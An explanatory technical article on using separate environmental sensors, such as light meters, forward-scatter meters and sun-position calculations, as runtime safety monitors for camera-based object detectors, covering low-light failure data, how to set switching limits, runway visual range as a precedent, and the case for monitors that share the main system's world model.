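# Separate environmental sensors as safety monitors for camera-based machine learning

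## Why low light defeats camera-based perception, and what a monitor does

A perception network is a machine-learned component that turns camera images into statements about the scene, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "runway here". Cars and drones already depend on such networks, and aviation engineers are working out how to use them safely. The networks can fail when the light or weather differs from that in their training images. One proposed safeguard is a monitor that uses a separate, simpler sensor to measure the conditions outside and stops the system from relying on the network when they become unsuitable. Engineers disagree about whether the extra sensor is worth having. Some would have the monitor use the main system's sensors instead, and others would have it examine the images or the inside of the network.

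Any such monitor has to catch failures like that of a search drone missing people at dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, trained YOLOv11, a widely used object detector, on well-lit drone images of actors playing lost or injured people. The detector found 89% of the people in clear test images, but only 18% when the same images were darkened to about a third of their original light. Its output didn't reveal the drop, because the remaining boxes were still accurately placed and a missed person produced no box, just as empty ground would.

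The detector's confidence scores are little help here. The detector gives a score to each box it draws, and the system discards boxes that score below a fixed threshold, but a person without a box has no score at all. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that a detector can lose recall (the share of real objects that it finds) while its confidence scores stay the same, and that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often its boxes are right, so that boxes scored at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detectors often lose calibration when the images differ from those used in training. Even perfect calibration would not reveal missed objects, because it applies only to the boxes the detector draws.

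Lowering the detector's threshold recovers some of the missed objects but adds false alarms. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear daytime driving images so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28–36% with the same threshold. Separate thresholds for night brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any driving system to act on.

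### What happens in the camera

Each pixel of an image sensor collects electrons, which arriving photons release during the exposure. Photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects *N* electrons on average will therefore vary by about √*N* from one exposure to the next, and this variation is called shot noise. The sensor's circuitry adds a further, roughly constant amount, the read noise σ. Together they give the signal-to-noise ratio:

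SNR = *N* / √(*N* + σ²)

Suppose the read noise is two electrons. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons then has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, one that collects 100 has a ratio of about 10, and one that collects four has a ratio of 1.4. At four electrons, the difference between a dark coat and the hedge behind it is smaller than the random noise in the pixels.

A camera can respond to fading light in two main ways. It can lengthen the exposure, which gathers more photons and so adds information, but anything that moves during the exposure blurs. A camera that takes 30 frames a second cannot expose each frame for longer than 33 milliseconds, and in that time a car crossing the view at 15 metres a second moves half a metre. The camera can also raise the gain, which multiplies the signal before it is stored. This brightens the picture but gathers no more light, and it multiplies the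 shot noise along with the signal, so the signal-to-shot-noise ratio stays the same.

Automatic exposure combines these adjustments to hold the average brightness of the picture near a target, so a picture taken at dusk can look about as bright as one taken at noon but contain much less information. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, measured the effect on a detector. They selected 500 brightly lit people in AODRaw, a collection of unprocessed sensor images, and reduced the electron counts in software while keeping the noise physically realistic. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places its boxes more tightly and raises fewer false alarms. In one version of the test, they raised the gain to cancel the darkening, as automatic exposure would. The pictures kept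 roughly their original brightness, but mAP for people fell from 0.30 at 235 electrons per pixel to 0.19 at two.

Without the extra gain, the score fell far more steeply, to 0.10 at 14 electrons and zero at three. Low light therefore does two kinds of damage. Noise destroys information, and a dark picture presents the surviving information in a form that the network has not learned to read. The second kind is partly avoidable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani left their darkened images dark, so the figures from their drone experiment probably overstate what a drone with good automatic exposure would lose at the same light level. They list whether brightness or noise drives the collapse as an open question. On the real photographs in AODRaw, where the camera had chosen its own settings, Pais and colleagues found mAP roughly level, between 0.28 and 0.35, from the darkest people to the brightest.

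### Glare, fog and rain do other damage

Low light reduces the signal across the whole image, whereas glare adds so much light that pixels saturate and bright areas lose detail. Reflections can also be mistaken for objects. In the drone tests, simulated sun glint on water raised the false alarms of one detector, Faster R-CNN, from 33 to 655, an increase an operator would notice, while its recall fell from 0.88 to 0.63.

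Fog, smoke and dust scatter light on its way to the camera. The standard model gives the brightness of a pixel as *I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *J* is the brightness of the object in clear air, *t* is the share of its light that gets through and *A* is the brightness of the scattering air. As *t* falls with distance, everything fades towards the colour of the fog, even when there is plenty of light. The harm depends on more than the loss of contrast. Simulated smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the drone images almost equally, but YOLOv11's recall was 0.39 in the smoke and 0.06 in the dust.

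Rain adds streaks and blur, whose effect depends on their size relative to the object. At the heaviest simulated setting, YOLOv11 lost less than four points of recall on the low-altitude images but nearly all of its recall on a second set taken from higher up. The simulated streaks grew with the size of the frame and were much longer relative to the people in the second set, so altitude itself may have mattered little. A monitor will need more than one instrument to cover all of these conditions. A light meter can register dusk and perhaps extreme sun, but it can give a normal reading in fog.

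### Measuring the light, and the loss

A light meter measures illuminance, the amount of visible light that falls on a surface per unit of area. Its unit is the lux, equal to one lumen per square metre. A full moon gives a few tenths of a lux, a street lamp about 10, and office lighting around 500. An overcast day gives several thousand lux and direct midday sun about 100,000. For a small lamp, illuminance falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 60 metres from a headlight receives a quarter as much light as one at 30 metres.

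Lux measures the light falling on a scene, not the brightness of the camera's picture. In the laboratory set-up of *E-VLA* (2026), a paper on controlling robots in the dark, most pixels fell below 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 once the light dropped under 75 lux, and objects were barely visible. People can easily find their way around a room at 75 lux, and a camera with a different sensor or a longer exposure would have produced a brighter picture. Some objects are also easier to detect in low light than others. In the lux-meter tests in *PaniCar* (2025), four detectors stayed highly confident about a parked car as daylight faded, provided that no emergency lights were flashing.

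Few experiments relate detection to measured lux. *A Novel 24 h × 7 Days Broken Wire Detection and Segmentation* (Wu, Xiong and Lin, 2025) did so for damaged wires in electrical substations, using a photometer to check the light. Its detector, designed for difficult lighting, scored an accuracy of 0.78 at 10–200 lux, 0.88 at 400–600 lux and 0.75 at 100,000–200,000 lux. An unmodified baseline scored only 0.41 and 0.43 at the lowest and highest light levels. The experiment tested wires rather than pedestrians and used wide lux bands, but its results suggest that a monitor may need an upper limit on light as well as a lower one.

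The drone experiment gives a finer picture of the decline, though in relative terms and not in lux. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors of different design on 862 images containing 1,097 people, with each threshold fixed in advance on clear images:

| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| 33% | 0.419 | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| 13% | 0.077 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
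| 4.5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

*Recall on the low-altitude drone images.*

The darkest step corresponds to a dim dusk exposure, not full night. mAP, which covers all thresholds, also collapsed, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the zeros. The researchers also tested YOLOv11 on real night images from another drone collection, and it found 2 of 759 people. But those images show lit city streets, while the training images show staged rescue scenes, so the change of setting explains part of that failure.

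In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from one driving dataset and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness from another. Performance fell by up to 62.9% at night, the largest figure for road vehicles. The same difficulty applies here, because the cameras, places and labelling changed along with the light, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

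A better-matched comparison shows a smaller loss. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used EuroCity Persons, a European collection of day and night street scenes. It measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine permitted false-alarm rates. One detector trained on daytime images missed 14% by day and 20% at night, and another missed 15% by day and 19% at night. On the benchmark's easier "reasonable" subset, the rates rose from 4% for both detectors by day to 11% and 10% at night.

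City streets at night have lamps and headlights, which partly explains why these detectors lost much less accuracy than the drone detectors. Training also explains some of the loss. After further training on 4,000 real night images, the first detector missed 14% at night, the same as by day, and the second missed 16%. Because the loss depends on the camera, the lighting and the training data, no single lux limit applies to every detector, and a usable limit has to come from tests of the particular system.

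### "Good light" as an assumption

The training domain is the range of conditions represented in the data from which the network learned. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as daylight without fog. Designers choose the ODD, so it may not match the training domain. For example, they may include dusk in the ODD even though the training data contains hardly any images taken at dusk.

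Ordinary testing can miss such a gap. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers usually split one large dataset into training and test images. Both sets then share the same conditions, so a high test score is poor evidence of how the model will perform in other conditions.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In its Example 42, the developers of an object classifier assume that it will be used only in good lighting, perhaps because of the sensor's abilities, past uses or the data available for training and testing. The guidance calls it crucial to recognise and record this key assumption.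 If someone later uses the system in low light, the classifications may no longer meet their safety requirements, even if the hardware still works and the code is unchanged.

AMLAS requires engineers to record the assumption, check key assumptions throughout operation, and provide mechanisms that reduce the risk when one fails. A companion example describes a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector is meant for daylight. The car monitors the light level and hands control back to the human driver when the level drops below a defined value. This brief example leaves the hard part to the engineer. To turn "good lighting" into something a machine can check, the engineer must choose the value, where to measure the light, and how long the level can dip (under a bridge, for example) before the system responds.

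### Network, monitor, switch and backup

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and can reject the network's output or trigger a fallback. Unlike test engineers, it does not have the correct answer for each image, so it has to use other evidence to assess whether the output is trustworthy.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic arrangement, which aviation engineers derived from older designs for conventional electronics. The network processes the camera image while the monitor checks whether the network is fit to use. A switch passes the network's output to the rest of the system as long as the monitor finds the network fit, and otherwise connects a backup function. The backup is a conventionally assured behaviour that does not depend on the network and may be much less capable. It might slow a car to a stop,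 or have a search drone mark the area as unsearched and fly home.

The older designs used either a monitor or a backup, and neither is enough alone. A monitor can disconnect a misleading output, but without a backup the system then has no output at all. A backup without a monitor depends on the main component to detect its own failure and disconnect itself. Fenn and colleagues doubt that machine-learned components can do this reliably, and the silent misses described above support that doubt.

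The arrangement makes safety depend largely on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so they need stronger evidence that they work than the network does (aviation grades this by development assurance levels). The monitor can check the network's inputs or outputs, or it can use an environmental channel, which is a separate sensor that measures the conditions outside. Fenn and colleagues illustrate the environmental channel with a network trained in high visibility and then used in low light.

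Designers have to decide how readily the monitor should reject the network, whatever condition it measures. With a limit of 400 lux, a car would stop using its pedestrian detector on every lit street at night, including the many times the detector would have been right. With a limit of 5 lux, the car would keep using the detector through most of dusk, even when it misses pedestrians without any warning. Fenn and colleagues therefore ask designers to work out how often the backup will be in control before they decide how good it needs to be.

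## The case for a separate sensor that measures the conditions

Fenn and colleagues consider where a monitor could get evidence that a network is unfit to use. They start with no monitor, find problems with the simpler designs, and arrive at a separate environmental sensor.

### From a lone network to a monitor with its own sensor

In a single-channel design, the network's output goes straight to the rest of the system. This is the simplest design, but the network must meet every safety requirement of the function it performs. Fenn and colleagues know of no broadly accepted way to establish how often a learned component will fail, and no agreed way to show that its developers were rigorous enough. They would consider using a network on its own only where safety requirements are minimal.

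The next design adds a backup and a monitor that reads the same inputs as the network. A small conventional program can reject an image that is entirely black or has impossible pixel values, but the network can still misread a valid image. To catch such errors, the monitor needs a model of the network accurate enough to predict which inputs the network will get wrong. Engineers can write such a model for a formula with a few variables, but generally not for a network that reads a million pixels. If they could, they would have had little reason to train a network. The network could instead report its own errors, but a detector that misses a person cannot report the miss.

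A monitor on the output side does not need to model the network. It compares each output with rules for what a safe output looks like. For example, a runway should grow steadily in the image as the aircraft approaches, and a pedestrian should not jump from one side of the road to the other between frames. These rules are hard to write, especially when the monitor has no access to the inputs. The output alone does not show, for instance, whether a report of no pedestrians is correct. Fenn and colleagues add that a network on fast, specialised hardware may produce its output sooner than expected, and the network and monitor can then fall out of step.

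A monitor can also check inputs and outputs together. This is the general form of runtime assurance, which adds trusted monitors and backups to a component that engineers cannot assure to the same level. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the same arrangement for a neural controller. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, and cite an automatic system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. But engineers can define that hazard as a distance from terrain, and no similar definition exists for an image in which a network will miss a person.

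In the last of these variants, the monitor uses its own sensor to measure environmental conditions that engineers already know degrade the network's performance. It only has to determine whether the conditions are within the ODD, so it doesn't need a model of the network or a rule for what counts as a plausible output.

### What the simpler question buys

Checking whether it is too dark is much easier than checking whether the network has missed someone. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make this comparison in a set of safety-argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They divide monitors into "guards" that check the environment, the network's internal health, or its behaviour. They note that a measure of whether a network is under stress is likely to be more complex than a photocell that detects bad lighting for a drone.

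The photocell also needs no machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping learned components out of the guards, because a guard requires more confidence than the network it protects, and learning could make its behaviour impossible to verify. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors that check for unfamiliar images are themselves learned. An engineer can put a light sensor in a test chamber, vary the light across the sensor's whole range and record when the monitor trips. Bloomfield and colleagues expect test evidence to be easier to obtain for such large changes in the environment, where the boundary is clear, than for subtle changes that a guard must infer from several measurements.

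*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader reason to expect this. Conventional safety monitors have a good record where engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and express the hazard as a rule. Camera perception does not fit this description well, because often only a neural network can interpret the image. An environmental channel avoids the problem by monitoring conditions that conventional instruments can measure.

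A separate sensor can also act earlier. A light meter gives the same reading whether or not a person is in view, so the monitor can reject the network's output at dusk before the first pedestrian appears. A monitor that relies on suspicious outputs may never be triggered, because the network produces no detection when it misses someone.

The camera's own processing also does not affect a separate sensor. Automatic exposure can keep an image's average brightness steady as dusk falls, so a monitor that checks this average may miss the change. Fenn and colleagues add that if the monitor receives images that software has already resized or normalised for the network, that software becomes part of the safety argument, and engineers must assure it to the monitor's level. A light meter with its own wiring does not depend on that software.

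A separately wired sensor can still fail from the same cause as the camera. Dirt on a windscreen, for instance, can impair both a camera and a light sensor behind it. *TIGARS Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends monitoring the environment as well as the vehicle, but warns designers against assuming that different components fail independently.

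### Two provisos

Fenn and colleagues say only that an independent channel "may provide additional confidence", and they attach two provisos. (They also record an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main system's sensors to be better than anything a monitor would carry.)

The first proviso is that engineers must understand well enough what makes the network perform badly. A monitor with a light meter will catch only darkness. If the network also fails on wet asphalt, and nobody has discovered this, the monitor will still indicate good conditions. Monitoring the operating domain requires engineers to define it completely, which Fenn and colleagues consider problematic for perception. Dario and colleagues go further, arguing that in most cases engineers use machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the domain well and so must let the network learn from examples.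 They also point out that a monitor of operating conditions can miss failures that occur well inside the permitted range.

The second proviso is that engineers must establish the causes of poor performance rigorously enough to support the level of assurance that the monitor requires. Knowledge of where the network fails normally comes from the network's own development, and Fenn and colleagues warn that this work may be less rigorous than the monitor needs. An excellent light meter could then be given an untrustworthy limit, drawn from a few hundred test images.

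Neither proviso defeats the argument for low light, because the physics is well understood and the drone and driving experiments described earlier show clear losses in the dark. But the provisos do limit the argument to conditions that someone has identified, measured and tested against the network in question.

### Choosing what to measure, and with what

The designer first has to replace a phrase such as "good lighting" with a quantity that an instrument can measure. The definition of an ODD used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, as Dario and colleagues quote it, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. The quantity could be light level, visibility, rain or the position of the sun, each of which needs a different instrument.

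**Light sensors.** Light striking a photodiode frees electrons in the silicon and produces a current almost proportional to the light's intensity. A filter matches the sensor's response to that of the human eye, so the reading is in lux, and a diffuser collects light from a wide range of directions. A simple circuit can compare the current with a fixed level without any software.

Light-dependent switching is already routine in cars. UN Regulation 48, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), requires automatic headlamps to respond to the surrounding light, for example at night or in a tunnel. It also allows them to respond to the time of day, the vehicle's location, rain or fog. In the trade press, Matha quotes headlamp rule text that sets a limit of 1,000 lux. That is a sensible level for turning on lamps, because turning them on needlessly does little harm, but it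 would be far too high for rejecting a pedestrian detector.

A light sensor's main weakness is that it measures the light only where it is mounted. A car beneath a street lamp may record 15 lux while a pedestrian 40 metres ahead stands in near darkness. Under a bridge, the sensor records shade while the camera faces a sunlit road. The sensor's aim matters as well. The ambient light sensor in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Performance Specification PC Based Runway Visual Range (RVR) System* (2006) points at the northern sky, six degrees above the horizon, so that the sun never shines straight into it. This gives a steady background reading, but a sensor aimed that way could not detect glare in a camera's view.

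**Forward-scatter meters** measure how cloudy the air is. A transmitter sends a beam through a small volume of open air, and a receiver to one side collects the light that droplets or flakes deflect towards it. Clear air deflects very little. The instrument uses this signal to estimate the extinction coefficient σ, the rate at which a beam loses light with distance. Fog scatters light mostly forwards, whereas snow scatters it more evenly, so the angle between beam and receiver affects the reading. Burnley, McKinney and colleagues report in *Federal Aviation Administration Requirements for Runway Visual Range* that one generation of FAA instruments responded equally to fog and snow at an angle of 42 degrees.

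A forward-scatter meter samples only the air between its two heads, so a fog bank 200 metres away does not affect the reading. Heat from the instrument can also thin the fog being measured. The FAA's accuracy requirements cover fog and snow but do not directly address smoke or dust. The drone detector's poor results in simulated dust suggest that this gap could matter for a perception network. The FAA mounts its sensors on poles beside the runway, and instruments like these are too large for a small drone to carry.

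**Rain sensors.** A car's rain sensor usually shines infrared light into the windscreen at a shallow angle. A dry outer surface reflects nearly all of it back to a photodiode, but water on the glass lets some escape, so the signal drops as the windscreen gets wetter. The sensor measures water on one patch of glass, including spray from a lorry on a dry day. This is useful for judging how water on the windscreen affects the view of a camera behind it, but much less useful for judging the effect of rain in the air between the camera and a distant person. Some weather-station instruments measure falling rain directly. Yodify's product listing *Present Weather Sensor FS11P* describes a forward-scatter sensor that detects the type and intensity of precipitation.

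**Computed sun position.** This needs no optical instrument at all. Given the date, time and location, a short program finds the sun's elevation *h* above the horizon:

sin *h* = sin *φ* sin *δ* + cos *φ* cos *δ* cos *H*

Here *φ* is the latitude, *δ* is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and *H* is the angle through which the Earth has turned since local solar noon. The program can also use the sun's compass bearing and the camera's direction to work out, before any glare occurs, when the sun will enter the picture.

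A calculation of the sun's position cannot account for clouds, tunnels, street lamps or sunlight reflected from water, and a wrong clock or vehicle location will make it wrong without any sign of an error. It works best alongside a light sensor. If the calculation puts the sun high in the sky and the sensor reads 5 lux, either the vehicle is somewhere dark or the sensor has failed. In both cases, the monitor has good reason to reject the network's output.

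### Setting the limit

The monitor compares each reading with a limit and switches to the backup when the light falls below it. The limit should be higher than the lowest light level at which the network performs acceptably, because the light can keep falling while the monitor responds and the backup takes control.

Consider a vehicle with these illustrative figures. Its network is acceptable above 50 lux, the light falls by 20 lux per second, and detection and handover together take two seconds. The light drops by 40 lux in that time, so the switch must begin while the true level is still 90 lux. Now suppose the sensor can read up to 10% high. At a true 90 lux it could show 99, and a limit of 90 would delay the switch until the true level had fallen to about 82. The designer must therefore set the limit at 99 lux. In general,

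limit = (*E* + *rT*)(1 + *ε*)

where *E* is the lowest acceptable light level, *r* is the fastest rate of fall, *T* is the total response time and *ε* is the largest fraction by which the sensor can read high.

Because of the margin, the vehicle may lose the use of its network anywhere below 110 lux, although the network is acceptable down to 50. A sensor that can read 10% high may also read 10% low, in which case it shows 99 lux when the true level is 110. A less accurate sensor needs a larger margin. The FAA allows its ambient light sensors an error of 20% either way, and with that tolerance the limit rises to 108 lux.

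The rate of fall has a far larger effect, as the same calculation shows for other situations:

| Rate of fall (lux per second) | True level when the switch must begin | Limit if the sensor can read 10% high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, roughly a clear dusk | 50.4 lux | 55.4 lux |
| 20, the example above | 90 lux | 99 lux |
| 200 | 450 lux | 495 lux |
| 2,000, a fast tunnel entry | 4,050 lux | 4,455 lux |

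*Illustrative limits for a network that is acceptable above 50 lux, with a two-second response.*

An environmental channel with a fixed limit suits gradual changes much better than sudden ones. The response time hardly matters at dusk, but at a tunnel entrance it makes the simple scheme unworkable, because a limit of 4,455 lux would rule out using the network on many overcast days. The designer could shorten the response, slow the vehicle before the entrance, or use a map to start the handover early.

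The formula also shows where the second proviso applies. Engineers can use conventional methods to measure the response time on the finished vehicle, calibrate the sensor to find its error, and survey how fast the light level falls on the intended routes. But the 50 lux figure depends on how a learned component behaves.

Bloomfield and colleagues list possible backup responses, ranging from temporarily correcting course or slowing down to stopping or abandoning the mission. They also mention a vehicle that switches networks according to outside conditions, using one by day and another at night or in fog. The fallback in that design is also learned, so it is not the conventionally assured backup that Fenn and colleagues have in mind.

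The monitor must then decide when to return control to the network. With a single limit of 99 lux, a car driving beneath a row of trees, where the light varies between 95 and 105 lux, would switch back and forth every few seconds. Each handover carries some risk, and Fenn and colleagues note that the switching behaviour may be a safety property. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a higher limit for returning to the network than for leaving it. The car might leave the network at 99 lux and return only when the reading has stayed above 130 for ten seconds. With the sensor reading 10% high, a reading of 130 means a true 118 lux, which still leaves time for another safe handover if the light begins to fall again. A wider gap between the two limits reduces the number of handovers but keeps the backup in control for longer.

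Spending too much time on the backup can itself be a safety problem. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a guard that reacts too readily can undermine confidence in the system or even make the wider system unsafe, as when a car brakes for no visible reason in fast traffic.

### Runway visual range

Airports have long used separate instruments to decide whether pilots may rely on sight. Runway visual range (RVR) is the distance over which a pilot on the centre line can see the runway's markings or lights. Burnley and colleagues describe three instruments that provide the measurements for calculating RVR. A forward-scatter meter measures the extinction coefficient σ, an ambient light sensor measures the background brightness *B*, and a third device measures the current in the runway-light circuits to find the lamps' intensity *I*. Measuring the current prevents the system from reporting a range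 based on lamps that are off.

Two formulas convert these measurements into a distance *R*. By day, a dark object is just visible when

0.05 = e^(−σ*R*)

and a light is just visible when

*E*ₜ = *I* e^(−σ*R*) / *R*²

where *E*ₜ is the faintest light that a pilot can detect. This threshold rises with the brightness of the background: log *E*ₜ = −5.7 + 0.64 log *B*. The system calculates both distances and reports the larger, because a pilot needs to see only one or the other.

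In fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.01 per metre, a dark object is visible by day from up to 300 metres away. Runway edge lights at their full 10,000 candelas are visible from up to about 430 metres against a bright daytime background of 10,000 candelas per square metre, and from up to about 780 metres at night.

RVR is a strong precedent for measuring conditions with separate instruments, but its calculation depends on the observer's eyesight as well as the weather. The 0.05 contrast threshold and the formula for *E*ₜ describe human vision. There is no such general formula for perception networks, and darkness that helps a pilot see lamps may stop a network from detecting an unlit person. Developers would have to measure the equivalent thresholds for each network.

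The treatment of errors carries over more directly. Burnley and colleagues explain that a reading above the true runway visual range (RVR) is dangerous because it lets pilots attempt approaches they should not. A reading that is too low usually does no harm unless it falls below the minimum and stops an approach. The FAA's specification therefore lets the system keep reporting when dirt or weather degrades it, as long as the reported range does not exceed the true one. When two ambient light sensors disagree, the system uses the brighter reading, which shortens the calculated range. If the lamp measurement is invalid, the system treats the lamps as off.

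Snow on the sensor windows can make the reported RVR too high, which is the dangerous direction. A blocked forward-scatter meter receives little scattered light, as it would in clear air. A blocked ambient light sensor records a dark background, against which the lamps would be visible from further away. The FAA therefore requires designers to prevent or detect clogging. On a car, a blocked light sensor would make the monitor reject the network because it would read as dark, which is inconvenient but normally safe. If the sensor were used to detect glare, the blockage would hide the danger. A designer therefore has to work out which direction of error is dangerous for each limit separately.

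The FAA specification also requires the system to reject readings that are out of range or change implausibly fast, and to sound an alarm if a sensor fails or the RVR drops below a preset limit. The self-checks must detect at least 90% of faults, so even this mature system may miss some.

Some features would not transfer to a moving vehicle. The RVR calculation uses 60-second averages of visibility and background light, which suits fog drifting over a runway. A running average of that length lags a steady change by about 30 seconds. In the lux example, that delay would raise the limit from 99 to 759 lux. Sensor placement is also easier at an airport. The FAA places visibility sensors at up to three points along a runway and lets each represent conditions up to 2,000 feet away, whereas a vehicle must carry its instruments. Even at an airport, RVR does not exactly match the pilot's view. The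 FAA's *Order 6560.10C CHG 1* (2011) specifies that RVR is a horizontal range, but a descending pilot looks down through the fog at a slant.

*CAT.OP.MPA.305 Commencement and continuation of approach* (2024), a rule from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), prohibits an aeroplane from continuing an instrument approach below 1,000 feet above the aerodrome if the measured runway visual range (RVR) is less than the minimum for that landing. Even if the RVR meets the minimum, the pilot must abandon the approach at a set height if the required lights or markings are not in sight. An earlier CAA wording allowed the approach to continue to that height even if the RVR fell below the minimum after the aircraft had passed 1,000 feet.

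That final check depends on the pilot noticing that the runway is not visible. A network that misses a pedestrian gives no sign that it has missed anything, so an environmental sensor has to work without a second check like the pilot's.

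## The case for a monitor that shares the main system's view of the world

A light meter can show that a street is too dark for a pedestrian detector, but a monitor that checks whether the car is about to hit someone needs the positions of the car, the road and the people, which a light meter can't measure. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, argue that the monitor should get this information from much the same sensors and software as the main system, and that engineers should put their effort into keeping it accurate.

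They divide a self-driving system into perception and action. Perception software combines readings from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors into a world model, a running description of the surroundings. It might list each nearby object's position, speed, type and likely intention, and map which patches of road are occupied. Action software uses the world model to plan what the car does next.

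Plans are easier to check than the world model they rely on. If a learned component proposes to overtake, conventional software can calculate whether the manoeuvre leaves enough room, given where the model places the other vehicles. But this check cannot account for a pedestrian who is missing from the model. Jha and colleagues therefore require the model to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the real world. The reverse need not hold. For example, a model that makes a cyclist half a metre too wide rules out some safe manoeuvres but permits no dangerous ones.

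### The dilemma for a monitor with its own perception

An independent monitor, as Jha and colleagues define it, has its own sensing and decides whether to intervene without much reference to the main system's plans. Automatic emergency braking, for example, activates when a fairly direct reading, usually from radar, shows something too close ahead. Such last-second protections work well for human drivers, but Jha and colleagues suspect they would be less effective against the unpredictable failures of an autonomous system. An independent lane-keeping monitor could also cause harm by steering the car back towards a cyclist after the main system has moved out to give her more room.

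An integrated monitor evaluates the plan itself, looking several time steps ahead. It needs a world model close to the main system's, and Jha and colleagues see no good way for it to build one separately. A model built with conventional software would probably be less accurate than the main system's, so the monitor would raise false alarms. If conventional software were accurate enough, the main system could use it too and would not need machine learning. A monitor that built its model with machine learning would be as hard to assure as the system it checks. A second learned system would also be expensive, and there would be less reason to trust it because it would probably get less development and testing than the first.

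They conclude that an integrated monitor should use the main system's world model, or build a "shadow" model from mostly the same sensors and software. They offer no evidence for their point about development effort, which is a prediction about budgets, and a manufacturer could choose to spend more on the monitor. Sharing also creates a risk, because an error in the shared perception can corrupt both the plan and the check on it.

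### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) were at first attracted to a monitor with its own simplified perception, but decided it would not work for cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when the proposed action would be a safety risk) and sensitive (keeping the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions).

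They argue that a monitor that has to perceive the scene can have any two of these properties, but not all three. Suppose, for example, that a simple monitor brakes when at least 10% of the lidar's reflections come from within the car's stopping distance. It will miss a motorcycle that accounts for only 5% of them. A threshold of 3% would catch the motorcycle, but the car would then brake for falling snow on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would solve both problems, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

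Aircraft controls have less of this difficulty. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the simpler control laws of the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. This works because the controller is the most complicated part of the system. In a self-driving car, perception is the most complicated and error-prone part, and a simple backup controller that relies on the same faulty perception cannot correct perception errors.

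A light meter with a fixed limit is verifiable, but as a car's only safeguard it would fail by the other two definitions. It would disable the pedestrian detector on a dark, empty road, where continuing to use it would endanger nobody, and it would do nothing about a person the detector misses at noon.

Yet the argument applies only if the monitor must tell a real obstacle from a harmless reflection. A light meter that only has to establish whether the light is above 99 lux can be simple enough to verify, trip whenever the light is too low, and otherwise let the network operate, except within the safety margin, which becomes excessive only where the light falls very fast. The argument therefore limits what a light meter can guarantee, but does not show that it measures light poorly. Jackson and colleagues accept that monitors lacking one of the properties can be useful, and deny only that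 such monitors are sufficient for safety.

### What Jha and colleagues do not reject

In their introduction, Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors for two jobs: last-second protection, and checking that the system is within its operational design domain (ODD), such as "on a freeway, in daylight". A light meter that checks for daylight does the second job. Because these monitors do something different from the main system, they find it plausible that conventional sensors and software could provide strong protection. For "overall assurance", they prefer integrated monitors.

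Fenn and colleagues instead present the paper as a critique of the environmental channel, and quote it as saying that the main system's perception functions will "surely be better resourced and more capable" than the monitor's. That sentence is not in the version that Jha and colleagues posted, or in the slides from their 2020 to 2022 talks on the work. It may come from the published chapter. The nearest passage in the posted version describes a redundant system as "surely the recipient of less development and validation resources". The redundant system in that passage is a monitor that uses machine learning to build its own world model. A photodiode does not interpret images, so the objection does not apply to it.

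The disagreement is therefore narrower than Fenn and colleagues suggest. It concerns how to catch errors that a light meter cannot detect because they occur while the car is within its ODD.

### Predicting what the sensors will report

Perception software usually works from the bottom up. A detector processes each new image, and the results update the world model. Jha and colleagues consider this fragile because many different scenes can produce the same image. They propose working mainly from the top down, using the world model to predict sensor readings, an approach known as predictive processing.

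In each cycle, the software projects the world model forward to the time of the next reading and calculates what each sensor should report. The prediction would probably be a list of objects and positions, since there is no need to predict every pixel. The sensor's own software, which may still include a learned detector, uses the prediction to decide where to look and returns the prediction error, which is the difference between what it found and what the model predicted. A small error leads to a small correction of the model, and a large one counts as a "surprise" that needs investigation.

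Jha and colleagues compare the method to a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking something through noisy measurements. For a single distance, the filter's correction is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction), with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

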